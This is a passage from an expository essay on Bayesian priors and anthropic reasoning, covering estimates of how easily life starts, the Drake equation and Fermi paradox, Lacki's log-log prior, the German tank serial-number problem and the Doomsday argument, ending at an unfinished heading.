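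The date of the common ancestor is a weaker point. Its 95% interval runs from 4.09 to 4.33 billion years ago, and the factor falls from 36 at the older limit to 8.4 at the younger. Kipping acknowledges that the estimate is recent and that further study could overturn it.

Evidence of an even earlier start might not help much. According to the formula, life within 20 million years of the first oceans would give a factor of 130. But Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, found that an earlier date can add almost no information once the time before life began is much shorter than the average wait at the highest rate we consider possible, because even that rate doesn't predict such an early start.

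### What the minimum odds leave out

A Bayes factor of 13 implies a 13 in 14 chance that life starts quickly only if we considered quick and slow starts equally likely beforehand. Someone who initially thought the odds were 100 to 1 against a quick start should now think they are about 8 to 1 against.

The calculation also treats all very low rates as one hypothesis. The Bayes factor is the same whether life starts on one Earth-like planet in a thousand or one in 10³⁰. Kipping's formula needs no prior over these rates, but it can't be used to judge how plausible they are.

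In his full 2020 estimate, Kipping rejected the log-uniform prior because nobody could justify a minimum rate. He imagined repeating Earth's history many times and put a Jeffreys prior on the share of repeats in which life starts. This prior gives only a 0.06% chance that the share is below one in a million, so it nearly rules out extreme rarity in advance. In their 2024 paper on technological species, he and Lewis used the log-uniform prior and treated the lack of a justified minimum as a reason for pessimism.

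Kipping also says his result applies only to planets with conditions like the early Earth's, which may be very rare.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compared Brewer's 2008 formula with a simplified version of Kipping's. They found the two compatible but based on different evidence. Brewer's uses only the date when life started, while Kipping's also uses how long we took to appear. Suppose life started half a billion years after Earth formed. Under Brewer's formula, the evidence is then about 3 times as probable with the best-fitting rate for life starting as with a tiny rate. Under the simplified Kipping formula, with a habitable period of 10 billion years, it is about 7 times as probable. Brewer and colleagues conclude that neither result rules out pessimism about life elsewhere.

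### Is our existence evidence?

All these calculations use only the time when life started on Earth, not the fact that it started. Carter argued that we were certain to observe life on Earth whether life is common or rare, so observing it can't favour either view. Whitmire (2023), in *Abiogenesis*, argued that this reasoning is mistaken.

Whitmire's objection is that Carter's reasoning would prevent any known fact from being evidence. If a coin lands heads three times, we judge whether it is fair by asking how probable three heads were before the tosses. Carter's reasoning would instead make that probability 1, whether or not the coin is fair, because the tosses have already happened. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, after a 1980 discussion by Clark Glymour. For example, astronomers knew about the odd motion of Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, but it still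 supported his theory. Whitmire therefore asks how probable life on Earth was before it started.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) corrects an error in Whitmire's first paper and expands on that paper's argument about timescales, which resembles Carter's argument about intelligence. Because the time life takes to start depends mainly on chemistry and the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star, Whitmire expects the first to be either much shorter or much longer than the second. To check this kind of reasoning, he compared the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides with the length of a year and found that only 38 were within a factor of ten of it.

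If life usually starts quickly, Earth was almost certain to have it. If life usually takes far longer to start than a planet stays habitable, Whitmire puts the probability that Earth would have it below one in ten. The Bayes factor in favor of a quick start is then above 10, and with equal prior odds, the probability that life usually starts quickly is above 91%. The figure of ten comes from how he defines "far longer". If the chance of life were 10⁻²⁰, the same reasoning would give a factor of 10²⁰, and our existence would be overwhelming evidence against extreme rarity.

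Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, explain why many people reject this kind of argument. If someone draws one ball from an urn of red and white balls and it is white, that is some evidence that white balls are common. But suppose you were asleep while someone drew an unknown number of balls, and they woke you only when the first white one appeared. You would see a white ball even if the urn held only one. Our observation of life on Earth is like the second case, because nobody could have woken up on a planet without life.

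Whitmire gives an example that seems to answer this objection. You could not have observed your failure to be conceived, but your existence is still evidence that your parents weren't using contraception. With a 1% chance of conception per year with contraception, an 85% chance without it, and equal prior odds, the probability that they weren't using it is 99%. However, both kinds of couple exist, and most people have parents who weren't using it. For the origin of life, we don't know whether it is easy or hard in our universe. Whitmire also gives a version in which conception is either easy or hard for everyone, but anyone who doubts his argument about life will have the same doubts about that version.

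Brewer and colleagues imagine a woman who knows nothing about the universe except that she exists. The more common life is, the more chances there are for someone exactly like her to exist. If she started from a log-uniform prior and considered only this, she would be 99.9% sure that life starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues consider this confidence absurd, because she could have spent her whole life in a prison cell.

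Their solution is to treat Alice as a random choice from all observers. If there are twice as many observers, someone like her is twice as likely to exist, but the chance of choosing her is half as large. The two effects cancel, leaving only the probability that at least one observer exists:

1 − (1−p)ᴺ

Here p is the chance that a suitable planet produces observers, and N is the number of suitable planets in the universe. This counts against a value of p only if that value is well below 1/N.

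Philosophers disagree about whether to treat ourselves as a random choice in this way. Barlow's *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2025) compares the main positions and notes that every known approach has paradoxical consequences. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) accepts Whitmire's argument and uses it to set a lower limit on the number of civilisations. But Bayes' theorem doesn't settle the dispute, which is about which principle to use for observers.

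### More planets, weaker evidence

Balbi and Lingam used the same formula to work out how small the chance p that life starts on a habitable planet could be, given that life started on at least one planet in the Galaxy. They tried three priors for p, with a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵. The table shows the value that p exceeds with 95% probability.

| Habitable planets in the Galaxy | Flat in p | Log-uniform | Flat in 1/p |
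|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the evidence | 0.049 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.015 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10,000 | 0.049 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 million | 0.049 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The flat prior and the prior flat in 1/p change little, as in Spiegel and Turner's analysis. The log-uniform prior changes a great deal, but the limit falls as the number of habitable planets rises. In this calculation, the more planets there are, the smaller the chance on each one needs to be to explain why life exists at all. This contrasts with the popular argument that life must be common because there are so many planets.

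Balbi and Lingam point out that if the conditions for life are so rare that the Galaxy has only ten habitable planets, then life probably starts fairly easily on those planets. The limits assume that life had to start in our own galaxy. People in any other galaxy could have asked the same question about theirs, so we could instead count the habitable planets in all galaxies. The log-uniform limit would then be far lower than one in ten million.

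## The Drake equation with broad distributions instead of best guesses

The origin of life is only one of the steps between a new star and a civilisation that we could detect. In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake multiplied all the steps together to estimate N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy:

N = (stars formed per year) × (share of stars with planets) × (habitable planets per star with planets) × (share of those where life starts) × (share of those where intelligence evolves) × (share of those that become detectable) × (years a civilisation stays detectable)

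The first six factors give the number of new civilisations per year, and multiplying that by how long each one lasts gives the number that exist at any one time. If one arose every ten years and each lasted 1,000 years, there would be about 100.

Most people who have filled in the Drake equation got a large number of civilizations, according to Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, yet astronomers have found none. People call this conflict the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch in 1950. Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox* points out that Fermi never made the argument named after him. Senator William Proxmire cited the argument in 1981 as a reason for ending NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

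Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the paradox comes from multiplying best guesses as if they were known values.

### Nine factors and 100 billion stars

Their first example is a simplified equation. Suppose a star produces a civilisation only if nine conditions hold, and our best guess for the probability of each is 0.1. The probability for one star is then 10⁻⁹. The Galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars, so we should expect about 100 civilisations, and the chance that there are none is

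(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

Now suppose we don't know the nine factors, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The average of each factor is still 0.1 and the expected number of civilisations is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is now 21%.

The average is a poor guide here because the product of nine uncertain factors has a very lopsided distribution. No factor can be more than twice its best guess, but any of them can be a tenth or a hundredth of it. The product is more than 100 civilisations in about 18% of cases, and those cases account for 87% of the average. The median is only about nine civilisations, and a quarter of cases give fewer than one.

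Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) gives a simpler illustration. God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads, and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

In both examples, the uncertainty applies to the whole Galaxy at once, so a factor that is very low for one star is very low for all of them. The chance of an empty Galaxy is large only for this reason. If the nine factors varied independently from star to star, stars with high values would offset stars with low ones, and 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ would be the correct chance.

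This is a good argument against treating best guesses as known values. But we can't use it to estimate the chance of an empty galaxy, because that depends on the ranges we choose. If each of the nine factors were between 0.05 and 0.15, the average would still be 100 civilisations, but the chance of an empty galaxy would be below one in a thousand.

### Published guesses and new ranges

Sandberg and colleagues filled in the real equation in two ways. First, they collected published estimates of each factor, drew one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The median N was about 100, but N was below 1 in about 30% of the results. Drawing the factors separately splits up sets of guesses that an author may have chosen to reach an expected answer.

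Sandberg and colleagues treat the published estimates as guesses. They think the estimates lean towards optimism, because people who doubt that aliens exist publish fewer of them. If even these optimistic guesses leave a 30% chance that N is below 1, an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise anyone who believes them.

In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, Fodor checked six of the lowest published values for life and intelligence and found that Sandberg and colleagues had misreported four. One was the chance that a chain of 120 nucleotides would form at random, which its author hadn't offered as an estimate for life. Another author had based his value entirely on the absence of alien probes. Using that value to judge whether the absence of aliens is surprising counts the same evidence twice. Sandberg and colleagues say that leaving out the very pessimistic estimates doesn't change the overall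 picture.

For the second analysis, they chose their own ranges. All but one of the factors have a log-uniform prior.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of habitable planets where life starts | Calculated from a rate (see below) |
| Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
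| Share of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The average of N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. There is a 52% chance that N is below 1, which Sandberg and colleagues interpret as our being alone in the Galaxy. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe is 38%.

### Two hundred orders of magnitude for the origin of life

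Sandberg and colleagues calculate the share of habitable planets where life starts at least once as 1 − e⁻ʳ, where r is the average number of times life would start on such a planet while conditions remain suitable. To get r, they multiply the rate at which life starts per cubic metre per year by the available volume and time.

The time could be anything from 10 million to 10 billion years. The volume could be a whole ocean or a few pockets of brine in floating ice. The largest uncertainty is the rate, which in one version of the model runs from 10⁻¹⁸⁸ to 10¹⁵, a range of just over 200 orders of magnitude.

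They justify this range partly by comparing the origin of life to a search through combinations. The first molecule that could copy itself may have needed a long chain of parts in the right order, and each extra part multiplies the odds against finding it by chance. Similarly, if proteins had to find their folded shape by trying shapes at random, even an ocean full of copies would take an astronomically long time. Proteins in living things fold quickly because they evolved to do so, but the first molecules had no such history. At the other extreme, life might start in any suitable puddle within minutes, and we wouldn't necessarily notice because existing organisms would outcompete it. Known chemical reaction rates, which differ by about 100 orders of magnitude, also support a wide range.

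Fodor objects that protein folding is a poor guide, since early life probably relied on unidentified catalysts that could have sped up the reactions enormously. Lumina also finds the range implausibly large. These are reasonable doubts about the lower end, but neither critic derives a better lower limit from chemistry.

With a range this wide, life starts either almost everywhere or almost nowhere. In the version Lumina thinks best matches the published results, log r follows a bell curve centred on r = 1, and the chance that life starts on between 1% and 99% of habitable planets is only about 5%. The distribution for the fraction of planets where life starts resembles the Haldane prior.

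So the model contains something very close to Slate Star Codex's coin. Half the probability is on values of r below 1, and nearly all of those mean an empty galaxy. If r is above 1, the other factors still leave about a 10% chance that N is below 1. Together, these give roughly a 55% chance that N is below 1, less a few points for values of r only slightly below 1. Widening the range further would hardly change this result, but moving its centre would, and nobody has a strong reason to put the centre at 1. With the 200-order range for the rate, the centre of r falls to about 10⁻⁷⁰, and Lumina finds an 84% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

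Others who re-ran the main version got lower numbers. Lumina found 48% for the Galaxy, and Fodor found 47%, with 26% for the observable universe instead of the published 38%. Lumina checked the original code and couldn't explain the gap, which may come from a difference in units. Lumina gave the bell curve a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, which is about 22 orders of magnitude. With a standard deviation of 50 *orders of magnitude*, the same model gives 52% for the Galaxy and about 39% for the observable universe, almost exactly the published figures.

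### Looking and finding no one

None of these percentages take into account that we haven't seen another civilization. Sandberg and colleagues added this evidence in several ways, each with a different assumption about what we would have noticed.

If astronomers have checked about 1,000 stars and found nothing, the chance that N is below 1 rises only from 52% to 53%. If we can rule out civilisations within 18 parsecs, or about 59 light years, the chance rises to 57%. Astronomers have also looked for civilisations that use much of a galaxy's energy. If half of all civilisations want to do this and 1% of those succeed, finding none raises the chance to 66%.

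The only large change comes from settlement. Even slow spacecraft could spread across the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age, and a civilisation living around many stars would be hard to wipe out. If we assume that some civilisations would spread and that we would have noticed, the chance that N is below 1 rises to 99.6%. Most of the evidence from the silence therefore depends on assumptions about how aliens behave.

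Some people argue from the silence that some step on the way to a civilisation spread across the Galaxy must be extremely unlikely. They call this step the Great Filter, and if it lies ahead of us, we should expect to die out. Sandberg and colleagues found that the silence lowers their estimates for life and intelligence much more than their estimate of how long civilisations last. This is because they were far less sure about life than about survival, and when a product turns out smaller than expected, updating by Bayes' theorem mostly lowers the estimates of the least certain factors.

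This reassurance also depends on the ranges. Sandberg says the conclusion could change if our uncertainty about the earlier steps fell below about seven orders of magnitude. An unlikely step in our past also doesn't make us safe from future disasters.

### What happens with other ranges

Fodor has three main objections: multiplying so many factors that can't exceed one favours an empty galaxy, the result comes mostly from the factor for the origin of life, and other reasonable ranges reverse the result.

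A reader of Fodor's critique replied that multiplying probabilities isn't biased, which is true when we know them. The difficulty comes from choosing a separate prior for each step. Suppose we know nothing about the chance that a planet produces a civilisation, and give it a flat prior from 0 to 1, so the median is one half. If we instead divide the process into ten steps and give each a flat prior, the median is about 1 in 16,000. With 20 steps it is about 1 in 350 million. The median falls even though we have learned nothing about planets and have only described the same process in more detail. As with the cube factory, flat priors on the steps don't produce a flat prior on the whole process.

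Fodor also points out that discovering a new way for life to start could lower the estimate in this model. The discovery would make us less certain of the rate, and widening the range adds very low values, while the share of planets with life can't go above one. But a new way for life to start can only make life more common, so someone who learns of one should also move the centre of the range upward.

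The table gives results from Sandberg and colleagues, Lumina and Fodor that test the other two objections. The zeros for life starting on a fixed share of planets follow from the ranges given above.

| Assumptions | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 52% | 38% |
| Life as in the main model, all other factors at their most optimistic | 41% | 32% |
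| Life starts on every habitable planet | 10% | 0% |
| Life starts on 16% of habitable planets | 17% | 0% |
| Life log-uniform over most published estimates | 50% | 0.004% |
| Fodor's preferred ranges | 6% | 0% |

Fodor is right about the observable universe, because only the extremely low values for the origin of life can make it empty. If life starts on every habitable planet, the lowest values of all the other factors give N = 10⁻⁵ for the Galaxy. The observable universe has almost 70 billion times as many stars, so even then it would contain more than 600,000 civilisations.

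The result for the Galaxy is more robust. When Fodor replaced the enormous range for how often life arises with one taken from the literature, the chance that we are alone stayed at about 50%. Lumina tried a prior that expects life on about one habitable planet in eleven, and still got 23%. The uncertainty in published guesses about the other factors is enough by itself to make it fairly likely that we are alone in the Galaxy.

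Fodor's preferred ranges count moons as possible homes for life and assume that life starts on at least 1% of habitable worlds. He bases that minimum partly on Lineweaver and Davis's figure of 13%, but most of that figure came from their flat prior. His ranges therefore lead to a crowded galaxy because he ruled out rare life in advance, not because the evidence favours one. Fodor himself writes that we learn more from the equation about the person using it than about aliens.

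Even his 6% is far higher than 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and it would remove much of the paradox, since events with a 6% chance happen often.

Lumina also asked how the estimates would change if scientists found microbes on Saturn's moon Titan that had started independently of life on Earth. The chance that we are alone in the Galaxy would fall from 48% to 6.6% in one version of the model, and from 84% to 6.6% in the other. The two versions would agree because both give little probability to anything between life almost everywhere and life almost nowhere. If we were instead certain from the start that life begins on 16% of habitable planets, the discovery would lower the chance only from 17% to 12.7%, and only because it would add moons to the list of habitable places.

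### Counting humanity

Sandberg and colleagues use the absence of aliens as evidence, but not the presence of humans. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, by Max Baak and Hella Snoek, uses both.

Let n be the expected number of detectable civilisations in the observable universe, including ours. The chance that at least one exists is

1 − e⁻ⁿ

This is 5% when n is 0.051. Baak and Snoek reject any smaller value with 95% confidence, because it would make our own existence too improbable. In their version of the model, this step lowers the chance that n is below 1 from 26% to 2.4%.

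The chance of being alone in the Galaxy falls much less, from 48% to 32%. The single civilisation that must exist could be anywhere in the observable universe, so the limit for our galaxy is only 8 × 10⁻¹³.

A sharp cut-off is a crude way to use the evidence, since it treats n = 0.050 as impossible but n = 0.052 as fitting the evidence as well as n = 1,000. If we instead weight each n by the chance that at least one civilisation exists, the probability that there is exactly one is about 0.9%. This would make their conclusion slightly stronger.

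The result depends much more on whether our existence counts as evidence than on the calculation. Baak and Snoek accept Whitmire's argument that it does, but acknowledge that this is still in dispute. If Carter was right that it doesn't, the figure stays at 26%.

Like Balbi and Lingam's limits, theirs falls as we count more planets. If the whole universe has a billion times as many planets as the observable part, n could be a billion times smaller, and if the universe is infinite, there is no limit.

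If we accept the premise and take n = 1 as the simplest estimate from a single case, there is a 42% chance that at least one other civilisation exists in the observable universe. But one observation is compatible with a wide range of values for n, and that chance rises from 2.5% when n is 0.051 to 92.5% when n is 4.

### Tegmark's argument and the missing floor

If humanity's existence doesn't limit how rare civilisations can be, we need another way to set the lower end of the range. The physicist Max Tegmark based an argument on this ignorance in a 2014 book, and *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) gives a simplified version of it.

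Let P be the probability that intelligent life arises on a given planet. The observable universe has about 5 × 10²⁰ rocky planets, so other intelligent life probably exists if P is above roughly 10⁻²¹. We don't know P even to within many orders of magnitude, which suggests a log-uniform prior, and we have no reason to set its lower limit at 10⁻²¹. If P could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, only 21 of the 100 orders of magnitude are above 10⁻²¹, so the chance that other intelligent life exists is 21%. If P could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the chance is 2%. Tegmark concluded that we are probably alone. Kipping and Lewis later used a similar argument about technological species.

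Lacki objects that this log-uniform prior can make its holder almost immune to evidence. Physics sets a kind of lower limit on P, because the observable universe can be in only a finite number of states, about e^(3 × 10¹²²). If P could be as low as one divided by that number, the prior gives a chance of around 10⁻¹²² that we are not alone.

Someone with a prior like that would have to dismiss any apparent detection of aliens as false, however strong the evidence. The detection might be a fraud, an equipment fault or a hallucination, and nobody can be sure that the chance of any of these is below one in 10¹²².

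Lacki shows this with an imaginary survey of 10 billion planets that reports one civilisation. He gives P a log-uniform prior with a minimum of 10 to the power −10¹⁰⁰. Even if a glitch has a one in 10 billion chance of producing the report, the probability that the report is right is only 10⁻⁹⁰. The report is strong evidence by ordinary standards, multiplying the odds by about 10¹⁰, but the odds started near 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

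Over a range this large, the log-uniform prior has the opposite fault to the flat prior, because it hardly allows for common things.

### Counting conditions instead of probabilities

Lacki's alternative starts from the reason people disagree. Optimists think that intelligent life needs only a few things to go right, and pessimists think that it needs thousands. Suppose it needs k independent conditions, each with a probability of one half. Then

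P = 2⁻ᵏ

P is 1/2 with one condition, 1/1,024 with ten, and about 10⁻³⁰ with 100. If we don't know the number of conditions, k, to within a factor of ten, we can give it a log-uniform prior, which makes 1 to 10 conditions as likely as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000.

To turn this into a prior on P, we solve for k, which gives k = −log P / log 2. Then log k is log(−log P) plus a constant, so a prior that is flat over log k is also flat over log(−log P). Lacki therefore calls it the log-log prior. Its density over P is proportional to 1/(P × |ln P|).

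The same model gives Tegmark's prior if k, the number of conditions, has a flat distribution instead of a log-uniform one, because log P is proportional to k. If k could be anything up to a billion, a flat prior gives a 90% chance that intelligence needs more than 100 million conditions. Few people who said they had no idea how many conditions there are would accept that probability.

We still need a maximum for k. Lacki's preferred one comes from the human genome, which has 3 billion letters, each with four possibilities. Picking the right letter from four is like meeting two conditions with a probability of one half, so the worst case is about 6 billion conditions. In the observable universe, we have company if k is below about 69, because 2⁶⁹ is roughly the number of rocky planets. The chance of that is

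log 69 / log 6,000,000,000 = 19%

Lacki gets 18%, because he changes the prior slightly so that it also works when P is close to 1. (The formula printed in his paper has the chances of being alone and having company the wrong way round, but his results are correct.)

His prior also lets evidence change the estimate. If the imaginary survey reports one civilisation, and the chance of a glitch producing that report is one in 100,000, then P is about 95% likely to be near one in 10 billion. If the chance of a glitch is one in 1,000, the figure is 15%. A sensible person would react in roughly this way to a surprising reading from a good but imperfect instrument.

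### Choosing the worst case

The genome is only one possible basis for the floor, which is the probability of getting one particular arrangement by chance. The table gives the chance that we are not alone in the observable universe for several other floors, with the log-uniform prior for comparison.

| What chance would have to arrange | Log-uniform prior | Log-log prior |
|---|---|---|
| The whole observable universe | 2 × 10⁻¹²¹ | 1.4% |
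| Every molecule in a human-sized organism | 5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 5.8% |
| Every molecule in a first cell | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 14% |
| The human genome | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 18% |
| The set of human proteins | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 22% |
| Only the rough shapes of those proteins | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 33% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the log-uniform answer changes by about 117 orders of magnitude, while the log-log answer changes by a factor of 24. Lacki's full range is 1.4% to 47%. The 47% figure combines the protein shapes with the largest number of separate chances for life that physics allows in the observable universe, about 4 × 10¹¹⁹ instead of 5 × 10²⁰. This increase of almost 100 orders of magnitude raises the answer only from 33% to 47%.

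So the choice of floor matters much less with the log-log prior, but it still matters. Lacki calculates an 84% chance that we are not alone if intelligence depends on a list of body traits with only about e¹⁰⁰ combinations. He leaves this figure out of his range because nobody knows how to write such a list.

The number of logarithms is also a choice. If even the order of magnitude of k is uncertain by orders of magnitude, we could take a third logarithm. By the same method, the 18% would then become about 50%, and the 1.4% about 28%. Lacki stops at two because we can imagine counting conditions, which is a better reason than there is for most defaults. But he treats the conditions as independent coin tosses, whereas evolution keeps partial successes and builds on them, so a genome with billions of letters doesn't need billions of lucky guesses.

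Lacki therefore treats the genome as a worst case rather than an estimate. That helps, but the prior still gives equal weight to every order of magnitude down to that worst case. Someone who thinks natural selection makes the bottom half of that range absurd would put the probability that we are not alone roughly twice as high.

Unlike Baak and Snoek, Lacki assumes that the universe is effectively infinite, so someone was bound to exist somewhere and our existence is no evidence about P. If the universe is finite, our existence rules out combinations of a small universe and a very small P. We would then need a joint prior on P and the size of the universe, and he finds no natural way to choose one. A prior that is even over both quantities on his double-log scale gives more weight to larger values of P than before.

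The 18% also doesn't account for the fact that we have detected no other civilisations. About 80% of that probability comes from values of P high enough for our own galaxy to have produced another civilisation. If we knew for certain that it hadn't, the chance of company anywhere in the observable universe would fall to about 4%. For the same reason, Lacki's prior is a reason to search nearby. If every civilisation left a trace that we could recognise, a survey of about 700 stars would cover half the probability of having company.

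### A prior for anything complex

Lacki suggests using similar priors for any complex phenomenon that might be rare, not just intelligence. The derivation requires only the number of places where the phenomenon could happen and a lower limit on its probability, which is set by the number of possible arrangements.

For life itself, he sets the floor of his prior at the chance assembly of a whole cell and gets a probability of about 15% that life exists elsewhere in the observable universe. He then updates on life's early start on Earth. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic scenario, the early start favours a high rate over a low one by a factor of 15. If early Earth offered as many separate chances for life as physics allows, the log-log prior gives a 19% probability that life starts quickly, and the early start raises it to 78%. If each planet gets only one chance, the early start raises the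 probability from about 2% to about 20%. Because the prior has a floor, much stronger evidence could settle the question, which no amount of evidence could do under a log-uniform prior with no floor.

Using the log-log prior for everything at once leads to contradictions. Intelligence requires life, and life with human memories requires intelligence. If we give each step its own log-log prior, the probability of the whole chain doesn't have a log-log prior, just as the product of ten probabilities with flat priors doesn't have a flat prior. We have to decide which phenomenon gets the log-log prior, and the priors for the others follow from that decision.

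Lacki also proposes a test. If the probabilities of complex phenomena are spread evenly on his scale, a random sample of about 1,000 stars, followed over their whole lives, should show about half of all the kinds of stellar phenomena in the observable universe. Astronomers could compare this prediction with their catalogues, whereas most priors of this kind can't be checked against data. But the catalogues omit phenomena too rare for anyone to have seen, so the test would face the same difficulty as with Corbet's butterflies.

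## The Doomsday argument and the count of German tanks

During the Second World War, statisticians used the serial numbers on a small sample of German tanks to estimate how many Germany was building. The Doomsday argument uses similar reasoning to estimate how many people will ever live. Its sample is a single number, your place in the order of human births.

### Estimating production from serial numbers

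In early 1943 a group at the American embassy in London began to study the markings on captured German equipment, starting with tyres (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947, *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*). Allied intelligence agencies believed that Germany made 900,000 to 1.2 million tyres a month, but the group estimated 175,500 from the markings. German records later showed a monthly average of 186,100 for 1943.

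The group then turned to tanks. The table shows monthly production.

| Month | Tanks built, from German records | Estimated from serial numbers | Estimated by intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The intelligence estimates were four and a half to eight times too high. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agencies, because they made their estimates in August 1942 and the statisticians didn't start until 1943.

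The basic method is simple. Suppose the factories number their tanks from 1 to N, and we capture k of them at random. Let m be the largest serial number we see. The m − k numbers below m that we haven't seen form k gaps, counting the one below our smallest number. The average gap is therefore (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. If we expect a gap of the same size above m, then

estimate of N = m + m/k − 1 = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

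For example, if we capture tanks 14, 61 and 90, the gaps contain 13, 46 and 28 numbers, or 29 on average, so we estimate that there are 90 + 29 = 119 tanks.

In *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021) derive the same formula from probabilities. If the largest number is m, the other k − 1 must come from the m − 1 numbers below it. Counting these samples gives the probability of each m, and the average m is k(N+1)/(k+1). Setting this equal to the observed m and solving for N gives m(1 + 1/k) − 1.

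The estimate is right on average, and it quickly becomes more precise as more tanks are captured. When N is large, its standard deviation is about 58% of N with one captured tank and 5% with 20.

*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) attributes the figure of 169 tanks to this formula. Ruggles and Brodie describe a messier calculation. German factories numbered tank chassis in blocks of 100 and often left the end of a block unused, so the statisticians also had to use the last two digits to estimate how much of each block the factories had filled. For one type of tank, 42% of the numbers in the sample fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last.

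Allied analysts came closer to using the formula when they estimated production of the Panther tank. Shortly before D-Day, they had only two Panthers to examine, each with 48 rubber-tyred wheels. Each tyre carried the number of the mould that made it. For one manufacturer, the highest mould number among about 20 tyres was 77, and the analysts added the average gap between numbers to get about 80 moulds. British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could make. Using the mould count and this rate, they estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The true figure was 276.

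### When the sample wasn't random

The formula assumes that every tank is equally likely to be sampled. O'Neill (2022), in *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement*, calls this assumption "tenuous" for captured tanks, since nobody chose them at random.

The statisticians knew this could be a problem. Aircraft tyres were only about 15% of production but almost 60% of their first sample, because many of the sampled tyres came from planes shot down over Britain. They separated the two kinds of tyre and checked that each manufacturer's share of the sample matched its estimated share of production.

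Their worst mistakes came from samples that didn't represent what they wanted to count. The people collecting markings neglected assault guns, and one had a reputation for being "Panther-happy". The estimates of assault gun production were 71% too low in 1942 and 62% too low in 1943. The first estimate of V-2 rocket production was 670, but Germany had built 1,900. The Germans had numbered their early experimental rockets in a separate series and never fired them at England or Belgium, so none were in the sample.

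The statisticians counted components of the V-1 flying bomb and estimated that Germany had built 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. The real number was probably no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal was holding up final assembly.

O'Neill proves that if the sample is random, only its largest number gives us information about the total. We can use the other numbers to test whether the sample is random, but we can't run that test with a single serial number.

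### From tanks to people

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the Doomsday argument, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it. By one estimate, which Brewer and colleagues use, about 50 billion people were born before anyone alive today. The argument treats a living person's place in the order of human births as a serial number drawn at random from those of everyone who will ever live.

Suppose the total could only be 100 billion or 100 trillion. The chance of having any particular rank is one in 100 billion if the total is 100 billion, and a thousand times smaller if it is 100 trillion. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance of the smaller total should now put it at 91%.

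We can also allow any total N. Let r be our rank, and give N a prior proportional to 1/N, the log-uniform prior. The likelihood is also 1/N for any total of at least r, and zero for smaller ones. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives

posterior density of N = r/N²

The probability that N is above some value X is then r/X. This is 5% when X is 20r, so there is a 95% chance that fewer than a trillion people (20 times our rank) will ever live. There is a 50% chance that the total is below 100 billion. At roughly 130 million births a year, humanity would reach 100 billion in about 400 years and a trillion in about 7,000.

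This result depends heavily on the prior because it uses only one number. The table shows the 95% upper limit on the total as a multiple of the largest number observed, assuming the total is large.

| Prior on the total | One serial number | 20 serial numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | No limit | 1.17 |
| Proportional to 1/N | 20 | 1.16 |
| Proportional to 1/N² | 4.5 | 1.15 |

The choice of prior hardly matters with a sample of 20 tanks, but with a single birth rank it changes the upper limit on the total from 4.5 times the rank to no limit. A flat prior gives no limit because it leaves a posterior proportional to 1/N, where N is the total, and the sum of 1/N over all possible totals is infinite.

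In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made a similar argument without choosing a prior. If we observe something at a random moment, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of its lifetime. Its future is 39 times as long as its past if 2.5% of its lifetime has passed, and 1/39 as long if 97.5% has passed. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so Gott predicted with 95% confidence that we would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. He concluded that we should start colonising space soon.

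If something has lasted for time T, Gott's rule gives a probability of t/(T+t) that it will end within a further time t. Laplace's rule gives the same probability when the trials are very short.

But as in the cube factory, the answer depends on which scale we choose. Counting years gives a 95% upper limit of 3.8 million more years. Counting births gives a limit of about 7,000 years at today's birth rate, because most of the people born so far lived in a small, recent part of our history.

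### Who draws the birth rank?

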